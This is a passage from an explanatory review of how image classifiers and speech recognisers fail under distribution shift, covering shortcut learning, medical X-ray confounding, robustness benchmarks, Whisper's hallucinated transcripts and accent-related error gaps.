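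Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute the explanation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They point out that the repainted cats also contained fragments of elephant outline, and that the elephant texture covered the background as well as the cat. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

Their own test removes one cue at a time and measures how much accuracy remains. When they smoothed away surface texture, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut the pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which preserves texture but breaks up local shapes, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. A ResNet-50 with a more modern training procedure kept 62%, so much of the weakness came from the older networks' training.

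The shuffling result is good evidence that texture alone was not enough for these networks. The smoothing result is weaker, because Burgert and colleagues found that the filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. In both studies, the older networks depended more than people do on small details and less on how those details fit together.

### Chest X-rays from another hospital

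A shortcut can be harder to spot in medical images. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on new X-rays from both places and from Indiana.

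The network's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network scored 0.931 on X-rays from the two hospital systems it was trained on and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

The high first score came largely from telling the hospitals apart. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH one, gives an AUC of 0.861. When tested on one hospital at a time, so that differences between hospitals couldn't help, the network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai X-rays and 0.733 on NIH ones.

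A network could easily take this shortcut. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two hospital systems. Their preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), mentions one obvious clue, the metal markers that label the left and right sides of the body, which differ from site to site.

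These results alone don't prove that the shortcut caused the drop, because Indiana's patients and scanners differed in other ways too. The researchers therefore built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When pneumonia was equally common in both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common in one of them, the network scored higher on its own test set but not in Indiana.

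Combining the hospitals may still have helped, since the combined network scored 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 for a network trained on NIH alone and 0.756 for one trained on Mount Sinai alone. But Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so these figures are uncertain. The clearer problem is that a doctor who saw only the 0.931 would have expected the combined network to do better in Indiana than it did.

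### Unusual poses and damaged pictures

*ObjectNet* tests whether classifiers depend on the usual way of photographing an object. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid thousands of people to photograph household objects at home. An app randomly chose the room, the camera angle and the object's rotation, so the 50,000 pictures include chairs lying on their sides and objects in rooms where they don't belong.

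ObjectNet has 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On the shared classes, six leading ImageNet classifiers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. In a preliminary test, seven annotators recognised about 95% of the objects. The classifiers' accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst backgrounds, 20 points between rotations and 15 points between camera angles.

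Training on ObjectNet images helped less than one might expect. Training the last layer of a 152-layer network on eight ObjectNet images per class raised its score from 29% to 39%, and using 64 per class raised it to 50%. Training only the last layer can't change the features that the rest of the network extracts, so retraining the whole network might have helped more.

Pose and background explain only part of the drop. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) argues that ObjectNet scenes often contain several objects, while ImageNet classifiers learned from pictures of individual objects. Some errors may therefore reflect uncertainty about which object to name.

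ImageNet-C instead keeps the original photographs and damages them. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Since some corruptions are harder than others, they compared each classifier's errors with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

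corruption error = 100 × (classifier's errors over the five levels) / (AlexNet's errors over the five levels)

Across the 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 made an average of 76.7% as many errors as AlexNet. On undamaged photographs it made only 55% as many, so its advantage was much smaller on damaged ones.

A second measure counts only the errors that damaging the images adds. A classifier whose error rate rises from 20% to 50% loses as much as one whose rate rises from 40% to 70%, although the first makes fewer errors both before and after the damage. By this measure, the newer networks were no more robust than AlexNet, and some were slightly less so. Hendrycks and Dietterich also cite earlier work in which training on one kind of blur did not prepare a network for other kinds.

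### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In the cow example, every well-trained classifier would follow the background, because that rule fits the training data better. But often several rules fit equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models with nearly the same test score but different behaviour on other data. Arbitrary details, such as the random starting weights, then determine which model a researcher gets.

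They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images, by varying only the final stage of training. The table shows the mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between versions in brackets. The corruptions are those of ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
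| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Low or high contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The 50 ResNets scored almost the same on ImageNet, but on pixelated images their scores could vary by chance from 15% to 24%. The small differences in their ImageNet scores were almost no help in predicting which would score best on a given corruption.

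Chance explains only a small part of the failure, though. All 50 networks lost more than 50 points on pixelated pictures and differed by only a few points, so the difficulty came from the procedure they shared.

Differences between versions may matter more in medicine, where a hospital would install a single model. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The versions performed alike on photographs from familiar cameras, but their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training (p = 0.007). Ten versions of a skin-disease classifier also varied more in accuracy on one skin type than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), but the researchers call that result exploratory.

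Transformers trained on COGS were similarly erratic when only the random seed changed.

### Wrong answers with high confidence

A classifier's stated confidence gives little protection against these failures. In the cow example, the cues agree on 86% of the training photographs and are right in 99.4% of those, so a classifier that has learned these proportions will be 99.4% confident whenever the cues agree. In the new region, the cues agree on only 14% of photographs, and both are wrong in about two thirds of those.

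Pictures of something that is in none of the classes cause a further problem. A standard classifier turns its scores into probabilities with a softmax. With only two classes,

P(cow) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_cow − s_camel))

where s is the score for each animal. If a cow photograph gets scores of 8 and 5, the classifier is 95% confident that it shows a cow. If a picture of a bicycle gets −5 and −8, there is hardly any evidence for either animal, but the difference is still 3, and the classifier is again 95% confident that it shows a cow.

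Training doesn't prepare a classifier for images outside its classes, because every training picture belongs to one of them. A network only needs features that separate those classes, and it can learn these without learning what a whole cow looks like. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 81% for a patch of elephant skin and 64% for a picture of a cat with elephant skin. Geirhos and colleagues mention an image-labelling network that described an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

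Designers can add a "none of these" class, but they have to choose examples for it, and a new kind of object may not resemble any of those examples.

### What made classifiers more robust

One remedy is augmentation, or training on altered copies of the training pictures. Repainting ImageNet made texture useless as a cue, and pasting cows onto sand would do the same for the background. Augmentation works best when the designer already knows which cue to make useless, and training on one alteration may not help with another.

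Another is to train for accuracy in the worst group instead of average accuracy. In the cow example, the designer would divide the photographs into those where the background matches the animal (95%) and those where it doesn't (5%). The background rule gets every photograph in the first group right and every one in the second wrong. If shape is equally reliable in both groups, the shape rule gets 90% right in each. Ordinary training favours the background rule because its average is higher, 95% against 90%. A method that minimizes the error in the worst group favours the shape rule because its accuracy there is 90%, against 0% for the background rule.

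The method needs someone to identify the groups, which is hard when nobody has noticed the shortcut. It also needs photographs of the exceptions, such as cows on sand, so it can't work if every cow in the training set stood on grass.

The largest gains have come with pretraining on broad collections of images. BiT scored twice as high as ResNet-50 on ObjectNet, though it was also a much larger network. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images from the web with their captions, did much better than ImageNet classifiers on the older robustness tests.

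The training data is a likely cause of CLIP's advantage, but it may have helped only by making the tests less unfamiliar. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that a search of LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, easily found pictures with the same kinds of noise, blur, weather and compression as ImageNet-C. It also cites studies showing that LAION overlaps with tests based on unusual styles, such as drawings. A model trained on such a collection can do well on these tests without handling distortions absent from its training data any better.

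### Image models in 2025 and 2026

To test that ability, Li and colleagues made six distortions that rarely occur on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, another cuts it into bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with stickers. They tested 58 models and 19 people on 16 broad classes.

The best models matched the best people on three of the distortions and clearly beat them on the other three. People still did better on the strongest version of the vertical-line distortion. The comparison slightly favours the models, because the researchers picked the best performer for each distortion and there were three times as many models as people. Even so, the result reverses that of a few years earlier, when people were far ahead.

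The distortions remained hard for many models. One large network, pretrained on two billion LAION images, recognised 99.8% of undistorted pictures but only 45.2% of mosaics and 24.6% of pictures with stickers. After training on these distortions, it recognised 80.6% of mosaics and 67.4% of pictures with stickers, so the distorted pictures still contained enough information to identify most of them.

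The models also made different mistakes from people, and Li and colleagues think the models very probably used the background. High accuracy on strange pictures therefore doesn't mean a model has stopped using shortcuts. It may have many cues, so it can still answer when one is missing.

Results with DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, are mixed. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that an object detector built on the model beat the previous record on COCO-O, a test of object detection under distribution shift, by a wide margin. *Stranger Things* (2026) tested how well models recognise objects without their usual neighbours, using a simple classifier on top of each model's fixed features. The gap in accuracy between typical and atypical surroundings grew from 19.3 points for the first DINO model to 21.5 for the second and 23.9 for the third, while the amount of pretraining data also grew with each model,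 reaching about 1.7 billion images for DINOv3.

Training the classifier on images of objects pasted into unusual scenes reduced DINOv3's gap to 6.0 points. Training the rest of the network as well eliminated the gap. Reliance on typical surroundings therefore comes partly from how a classifier uses the features and partly from the features themselves.

Ordinary image edits also still cause errors. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of edit, such as compression and changes of brightness. They measured how much each edit changed the list of numbers a model uses to represent the picture, and found the models generally not robust. This test is stricter than accuracy because the numbers can change without changing the model's answer, but the edits also made classification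 worse.

### Held-out combinations of attributes

Vision researchers have also built tests much closer to SCAN and CFQ, in which models must recognise new combinations of familiar attributes such as size, shape and colour. For example, a model trained on red cubes and blue balls might have to name both the colour and the shape of a blue cube. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained and tested more than 5,000 models this way on six datasets. They counted an answer as correct only if the model got every attribute right.

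They describe the difficulty of a test by a number c, the smallest number of attributes that a test picture may share with the most similar training picture. Suppose there are three attributes and the test picture shows a small blue cube:

- With c = 3, the training set contains small blue cubes, as in a random split.
- With c = 2, it has none, but it has pictures that match on two attributes, such as large blue cubes.
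- With c = 1, it may have no picture that matches on more than one attribute, so even the pair "blue" and "cube" can be new.
- With c = 0, an attribute value itself can be new, such as a colour that never occurred in training.

A network that has learned "blue cube" as a single unit can pass the test with c = 2 but not with c = 1. On two of the datasets, most models scored close to 100% when c was 2 or more and did much worse when it was 1. Nearly all the models scored perfectly on a random split, and none could handle new attribute values. Like compound divergence, c measures the degree of novelty, but it counts shared parts, while compound divergence compares proportions.

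Networks pretrained on ImageNet generally did worse than those trained from scratch, whereas pretraining helped language models on CFQ. One possible reason is that ImageNet photographs have one label each, so a network can learn to predict the labels without separating an object's colour from its shape. ImageNet is also far smaller than the text datasets used to train language models, so the result is weak evidence about models such as DINOv3.

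Giving each attribute its own network helped a lot, but made the system several times larger. Camposampiero and colleagues found a smaller design that gives each attribute only its own first layer and shares the rest, which adds at most 16% to the size. The table shows accuracy on new combinations for ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, on four of the datasets.

| Dataset | One shared network | Separate first layers | Separate networks |
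| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I-RAVEN | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| CLEVR | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |
| Cars3D | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| MPI3D | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |

Even completely separate networks often failed. A network that only has to name the shape can still use colour as a clue if, for example, most cubes in training were red.

The variety of the training combinations also matters more than the number of pictures. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that more attribute values and combinations helped, but more pictures of the same combinations did not. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports the same for networks that generate images. With four shapes and eight colours, models trained on 24 of the 32 combinations drew the other eight correctly every time. Extra verbs had a similar effect on SCAN.

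A random split can hide the benefit of varied training pictures. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026), reducing the variety of the training pictures raised accuracy on familiar combinations, because there were fewer to learn, but lowered it on new ones. A researcher who chose a training set by its random-split score would choose the less varied one, just as the researcher in the cow example would choose the background rule.

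### How a missing combination differs from a shortcut

A picture of a cow on sand can test both whether a classifier handles an unfamiliar combination and whether it uses a shortcut, such as relying on the background. Its training images include cows and sand, but few or no cows on sand. In both kinds of failure, more than one rule fits the training data, and testing on a random split doesn't show which rule the classifier learned. More varied training data helps with both.

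An image classifier can label a cow on sand correctly by ignoring the sand, since the background shouldn't affect the answer, and "cow" is a label it has given many times before. In SCAN, a network given the command "jump twice" has to use both words, and the correct output, JUMP JUMP, is a sequence it has never produced. It has to apply a rule for combining the words, which a classifier choosing a single label doesn't need.

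Tests that ask a network to name an object's attributes in new combinations fall between tests with unfamiliar backgrounds and tests of composition. To name the colour of a blue cube, a network should ignore its shape, and vice versa, so each attribute acts like a background for the other. The full answer is a new combination, but it is only a list of labels whose meanings don't depend on their order or grouping. A good score is therefore weaker evidence of composition than a good score on CFQ, where a network has to work out which verb applies to which film.

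## Why speech recognisers fail on unfamiliar speech

A speech recogniser turns a recording into a sequence of words, whereas an image classifier chooses one label from a fixed list. The networks in the SCAN experiments also produced sequences, turning commands into actions. A speech recogniser can fail because the recording sounds different from those it was trained on, or because it has learned which words usually follow one another and the speaker uses a less common sequence.

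### From sound to text

Fang, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards*, describe the steps in Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI. (ASR stands for automatic speech recognition.)

1. A program measures how strong the sound is in each of a series of frequency bands, many times a second. These measurements are the acoustic features. They form a grid with one row for each band and one column for each moment.
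2. An encoder turns the grid into a list of vectors, h, that represent the sound.
3. A decoder writes the text one token at a time. At each step it computes P(next token | tokens so far, h), the probability of each possible next token given the text so far and the sound.

The decoder needs the text so far because sound alone often doesn't determine the word. "Tea" and "tee" sound the same, but "tea" is far more likely after "a cup of".

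Older recognisers divided this work between an acoustic model, which learned from recordings, and a language model, which learned from text. For two candidate words A and B, they combined the two roughly like this:

odds of A over B = (how much better A fits the sound) × (how much likelier A is after the previous words)

A modern decoder learns both parts together, but the formula is still a useful guide. The first factor is usually large in a clear recording and determines the outcome, but in an unclear one it is close to 1, so the second factor determines the outcome.

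### Word error rate

The standard score is the word error rate. A program lines up the transcript with what the speaker said and counts the wrong words (substitutions, S), missing words (deletions, D) and added words (insertions, I). It then divides by N, the number of words spoken:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

For Chinese, Japanese and Korean, researchers usually count characters instead of words.

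The word error rate can exceed 100%. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recording that breaks off after four words, "so Putin took the". One system transcribed all four correctly, then added 16 more, beginning "measure of the West". With no substitutions, no deletions and 16 insertions, the rate is 16/4, or 400%. An empty transcript would have scored 100%, because it would have missed only the four words.

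The score also counts every error equally. Transcribing "no I can" as "no I can't" is one error in three words, and so is transcribing "the" as "a" in another three-word phrase, but only the first error reverses the meaning.

### Human parity and the speakers it left out

Tay and colleagues trace the claim that recognisers had reached "human parity" to Amodei and colleagues (2016) and Xiong and colleagues (2017). Recognisers now routinely achieve error rates below 5% on standard test sets, but those rates apply only to speech like that in the test sets.

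In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched 2,141 short recordings from each group by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. All five systems showed a large gap, the smallest being Microsoft's (27% against 15%) and the largest Apple's (45% against 23%). The error rate exceeded 50% on 23% of the recordings of Black speakers, compared with 1.6% of those of white speakers.

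The researchers then looked for the part of the systems responsible. They ruled out vocabulary because the systems' transcripts contained at least 98% of the words that either group used. To test the language models, they measured perplexity, roughly the number of plausible next words a model chooses between. They couldn't examine the companies' own models, so they used public ones, including GPT-2. Its perplexity was 45 for the Black speakers' words and 55 for the white speakers', so the Black speakers' words were, if anything, easier to predict.

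Finally, they found 206 pairs of recordings in which a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age said the same short phrase, such as "and my mother was a". Across the five systems, the error rates averaged 19% for the Black speakers and 10% for the white speakers. Since the wording was the same, the systems must have had trouble with pronunciation, rhythm or pitch. The researchers think the companies had probably trained on too few recordings of Black speakers.

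The white speakers all lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States, which weakens the comparison. Another weakness is that the recordings from Princeville, North Carolina, where errors were most common, were made on cassette tape in 2004. But errors were also common in the digital recordings from Washington, and they rose with the number of African American English features in a person's speech. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used few such features, the median error rate was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento.

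### Whisper's broader training data

OpenAI released Whisper in 2022 after training it on 680,000 hours of loosely labelled audio. Because the training data is so varied, fewer recordings should be unfamiliar to the model. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI advertised Whisper as being at or near "human level robustness and accuracy".

Later results partly support this. In tests by Tay and colleagues, the large version of Whisper had an error rate of 4.2% on clean read English, 4.1% on English in a range of accents, and 21.7% on English-speaking children. As with CLIP and photographs from the web, broad training data may remove a gap by making the test less unfamiliar, without helping much with speech that is still rare in training.

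### WildASR and the effect of bad sound

In March 2026, Tay and colleagues at Boson AI published WildASR, a benchmark that separates three kinds of shift: the recording environment, the speaker, and the way people use language. It covers English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and every recording starts from a real human voice. They tested seven systems: Whisper Large V3, GPT-4o Transcribe, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen2-Audio, Nova 2 and Scribe V1. On clean read speech, the error rate averaged 5.7% across all systems and languages.

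The environment tests used recordings of people reading aloud or in conversation, with the sound altered but the words unchanged. The table shows the average English word error rate.

| Change to the recording | Read speech | Conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.1% | 19.9% |
| Echo | 9.5% | 31.9% |
| Distant microphone | 15.8% | 26.0% |
| Landline or internet call | 10.4% | 20.5% |
| Older mobile phone | 5.2% | 22.9% |
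| Clipping (recorded too loud) | 15.6% | 30.6% |
| Short gaps filled with noise | 6.7% | 87.6% |

Even on unaltered recordings, the error rate for conversation was nearly five times that for read speech. The researchers then inserted three or five bursts of steady noise between stretches of speech, each lasting 0.2 or 0.4 seconds. This had a small effect on read speech and a huge one on conversation, even though it added at most two seconds of noise to a recording and removed no words.

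The same gaps raised the error rate for Chinese conversation from 14.6% to 24.9%, but for Japanese from 19.7% to 138.7% and for Korean from 19.5% to 140.5%. Wrong and missing characters can account for at most 100%, so a large part of the Japanese error must have been text that nobody said, at least about 39 added characters for every 100 spoken. The words were as loud as before, so mishearing faint speech does not explain most of the errors in these two languages.

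These averages can hide big differences between systems. The 10.4% average for landline calls is high almost entirely because of Qwen2-Audio, whose error rate rose from 5.8% to 48.3%, while the other six averaged about 4%. With a distant microphone, Nova 2 had an error rate of 71%, while the others averaged under 7%. A few weak systems may have raised the conversation average in the same way, but even Gemini 3 Pro, which had the lowest error rate on clean read speech (3.8% over the four languages), had 61.2% on conversation with noise gaps.

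People had little difficulty transcribing samples from WildASR. Their average error rate was 4.7%, although Tay and colleagues don't say how many listeners took part.

### Children, accents and cut-off speech

The next table gives the lowest and highest error rates among the seven systems on unaltered recordings of other speakers, on utterances of fewer than six words or characters, and on speech that the researchers cut off partway through.

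| Speech | English | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accents | 2.2% to 6.8% | 7.5% to 62.5% |
| Older adults | 0.2% to 2.9% | 18.6% to 52.6% |
| Children | 18.2% to 29.4% | 23.4% to 65.1% |
| Short utterances | 38.7% to 73.9% | 21.4% to 57.6% |
| Cut-off speech | 10.6% to 38.1% | 20.5% to 35.0% |

The good English results for accents and older adults call for some caution. Canadian and Australian speakers are two of the largest groups in the accent set, and "older" means 50 or over. Errors were even rarer on the older speakers than on the clean read speech, so the older-adult set is hardly a difficult shift.

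The Chinese accents are regional varieties of Mandarin. Qwen2-Audio, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had an error rate of 7.5% on them, compared with 37.9% for the next best system. Yet it was one of the weaker systems on clean read English. Tay and colleagues suggest that its training data covered more kinds of Chinese. The same accent can evidently be in-distribution for one system and out-of-distribution for another.

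Children's speech was hard for every system in both languages. Children have higher voices and irregular rhythm, and they often hesitate. To test whether artificial voices could replace real ones, the researchers had a speech generator read the children's words in a child's voice. Whisper's error rate was 3.7% on this artificial speech and 21.7% on the children's real speech. The generator had copied the pitch but not the hesitations and unsteady pronunciation, so pitch alone can't explain the difficulty.

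Short utterances have high error rates partly because word error rate divides the number of errors by the number of words spoken. One system responded to the single word "Yeah" with a 16-word apology that it could not listen to audio files. That counts as one substitution and 15 insertions, an error rate of 1,600%, and a few such responses can dominate an average. Short utterances are also harder to recognise because they give the decoder little sound and no earlier words to use as context.

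Cut-off speech shows most directly how a decoder relies on patterns in its training data. Sentences in ordinary training data are nearly always complete, so a decoder that completes them is usually right. But a live voice assistant often receives unfinished sentences, because the connection drops or the software registers the end of speech too early. Tay and colleagues point out that the difference between "delete" and "delete all" matters a great deal if a program acts on the transcript.

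### Words nobody said

Researchers call fluent text with no basis in the recording a hallucination. Silence or noise fits every word about equally badly, so under the formula for combining sound and expectation, the next word depends on the previous words. The decoder would be correct to end the transcript, but it does so only if the end marker is the most likely next token. Once it writes an invented word, that word is added to the previous words and makes a plausible continuation more likely.

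For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues sent 13,140 recordings, mostly about a sentence long, to OpenAI's Whisper service in spring 2023. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%, contained text that nobody had spoken. After one person said "Cinderella danced with the prince and", Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" After another said "pick the bread and peanut butter", it added an instruction about softened butter in a mixing bowl. About 38% of these transcripts contained something harmful, such as violence, a false health condition or a made-up name.

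The true rate was probably higher. The researchers looked for inventions by transcribing each recording twice and comparing the results, so they would have missed any that were identical in both transcripts.

The rate of inventions was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Silence or background noise took up 41% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 15% of the rest, and the researchers propose that long pauses cause inventions. Their statistical model supports a modest effect. Raising that share from 15% to 41% increases the estimated odds of an invention by about 28%, with the number of words and the speaker's characteristics held constant. The noise gaps in WildASR are stronger evidence, because recognition of the same recordings got worse when the gaps were the only change.

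OpenAI updated Whisper in late 2023, and in December only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced invented text. Koenecke and colleagues found no invented text when they ran the 187 recordings through five other companies' systems, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the test couldn't show where the other systems fail. WildASR has since found invented content from all seven systems it tested. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that two newer recognisers, Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, each produced text for 25.2% of a set of noise recordings without speech.

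How often Whisper produces text for recordings without speech varies widely with the sounds chosen. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tested how the type and length of a sound affect what Whisper writes. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), the large version produced text for 40.3% of the recordings, often subtitle phrases or repeated acknowledgements. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured 86.9% for the same model on a different set of recordings.

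Several repairs work well on this narrow problem. Aparin and colleagues adjusted the encoder's internal activity and cut the rate of invented text from 86.9% to 27.3%, with slightly more errors on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a cut of over 80% with no loss of accuracy on speech. Another approach is to delete any transcribed phrase that appears on a list of common inventions, but this would also delete "thank you" when somebody really says it.

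Whisper's faults can also spread to other systems because, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes, developers train other recognisers on Whisper's transcripts. But each of these recognisers has to be tested for the faults, because *Calm-Whisper* cites evidence that one of them, Distil-Whisper, hallucinates less than Whisper on long recordings.

### Accents and online recordings in 2026

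Two other studies from 2026 found large gaps between standard test sets and other speech. For *GigaSpeechBench*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 690 hours of mostly spontaneous speech from YouTube. On Indonesian, the lowest error rate of any system was 2.9% on a standard set of read speech and 14.9% on the YouTube recordings. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, which achieved the 2.9%, had an error rate of 22.9% on the YouTube recordings. Some of the researchers work at Alibaba, whose systems often ranked first, so the rankings deserve more caution than the gap.

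They also tested six English accents, with ten hours of speech each. The lowest error rate for each accent ranged from 7.0% for Indian English to 23.7% for Scottish English, so the hardest accent came from a country where most people speak English from birth. On Chinese-accented English, GPT-4o Transcribe had an error rate of 66.1%, compared with Whisper's 17.3%, although GPT-4o Transcribe's error rate on WildASR's accent set was only 2.6%. Online recordings combine accents with noise, overlapping voices and casual speech, so these figures don't isolate the effect of accent.

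Dahal and Dahal (2026), in *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition*, recorded 57 people from Nepal speaking English. Two versions of Whisper and two other open recognisers had error rates from 38% to 55% on these recordings. The recognisers' developers report 2% to 4% on LibriSpeech, a standard set of audiobook recordings. About 93% of the sessions with the Nepali speakers were clean or only slightly noisy, so noise is unlikely to be the main cause of the higher error rates.

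Dahal and Dahal say the comparison is not controlled, because they took the LibriSpeech figures from the developers instead of running those tests themselves. Scoring methods may also differ, for example in how they treat punctuation and numerals. Whisper's large version had an error rate of 38% here and 7.9% on the Indian English in GigaSpeechBench, and it would be surprising if accent alone made such a difference between neighbouring countries. The direction of the result is believable, but its size is uncertain.

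### Training on simulated noise

If recognisers fail because a sound is unfamiliar, developers can train them on more kinds of sound. In *Mega-ASR*, Xie, Pang and colleagues (2026) simulated seven effects, such as noise, echo, distance and dropouts in transmission. They combined these into 54 realistic mixtures of two to five effects each, such as distance with echo for a church. They then trained an existing recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, on the resulting 2.4 million damaged recordings.

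Its average error rate on three noisy test sets fell from 7.9% to 6.7%. On the noisiest recordings in one set, where speech and noise were equally loud, it fell from 24.0% to 19.8%. Training on simulated data does not always help with real noise, so Xie and colleagues also tested real recordings with several kinds of damage at once. The error rate fell from 3.3% to 2.7% on these recordings, a similar proportion to the fall from 5.4% to 4.6% on simulated mixtures. But it rose slightly, from 2.2% to 2.4%, on real recordings made from a distance.

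The training also made recognition of clean speech slightly worse, with the error rate on LibriSpeech rising from 1.62% to 1.78%. Adding a small classifier that sends clean recordings to the original model and damaged ones to the new model lowered the rate to 1.63% and kept nearly all of the improvement on noisy speech.

Xie and colleagues noticed that the type of mistake changes as the sound gets worse. Below an error rate of about 30%, the recogniser mostly confused individual words, but above that it began to drop or invent whole sentences. They therefore rewarded it mainly for correct words on easier recordings and for preserving the sentence on harder ones.

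Training a speech recogniser on more accents doesn't always help. In *PAREDA*, Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026) tested a medium-sized Whisper model on discussions of research papers by speakers with Australian, Indian and Chinese accents. Further training on a large, general collection of accented speech raised the model's error rate from 13.5% to 15.8%. Training it next on the discussions themselves lowered the rate to 4.5%. However, the dataset has only one speaker per accent, so the same three voices were in the training and test data, and the 4.5% is weak evidence of how well the model would recognise new speakers.

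### Adapting to each recording

A recogniser can also adapt during use, without correct transcripts. Some earlier methods do this by making the model more confident in its own answers, but Fang and colleagues found that this can increase errors. They added noise to LibriSpeech and selected the 100 recordings on which Whisper's smallest version was most confident. Its error rate on these recordings was 83.6%, and one confidence-based method raised it to 122.4%.

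Their own method uses a separate model, CLAP, that scores how well a text matches a sound:

1. Whisper transcribes the recording in the ordinary way.
2. It produces four more transcripts with some randomness, so that they differ.
3. CLAP scores all the transcripts.
4. The program changes Whisper's weights, and a few extra numbers at the start of the decoder's input, to make transcripts with above-average scores more likely.
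5. Whisper transcribes the recording again, and the program then restores the original weights.

This lowered the smallest Whisper model's average error rate from 32.7% to 28.6% over eight kinds of background noise, and from 32.1% to 28.2% over six foreign accents. On the 100 confident recordings, the error rate reached 45.2%. Among the accents, the error rate fell from 32.7% to 22.9% for Arabic speakers of English but rose slightly for Korean speakers. CLAP's scores correlate only moderately with the error rate (−0.43), which limits how much they can correct. The resulting transcripts still have more than one error for every four words, but this model has only 39 million weights, and larger ones have much lower error rates before any correction.

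### Unfamiliar sounds and new combinations of words

Most of these failures differ from those on SCAN and CFQ. In the noise tests and the identical phrases, only the sound changed, not the words or their order. A recogniser also has less composing to do than a network that interprets commands. Given a clear recording of "jump twice", it only has to write the two words in order, without working out that they mean two jumps.

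New combinations can still cause errors, because the decoder assigns higher probability to word sequences that were common in training. A Black speaker in the 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues said "he a pastor", a normal construction in African American English. GPT-2's perplexity was 305 for this phrase and 67 for "he's a pastor". Suppose a decoder gives "he's" ten times the probability of "he" here. If a clear recording fits "he" a hundred times better, the odds are 10 to 1 for the correct word, but if noise reduces that hundred to three, they become about 3 to 1 for the wrong one. A recogniser may therefore get an uncommon combination right in clear speech but wrong in noise or an unfamiliar accent.

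Words that were rare in training pose a separate difficulty, because they are new parts rather than new combinations of known parts. In research discussions recorded by Jin and colleagues, the smallest Whisper model got 35 of 117 technical terms wrong, but only 62 of 966 grammatical words.

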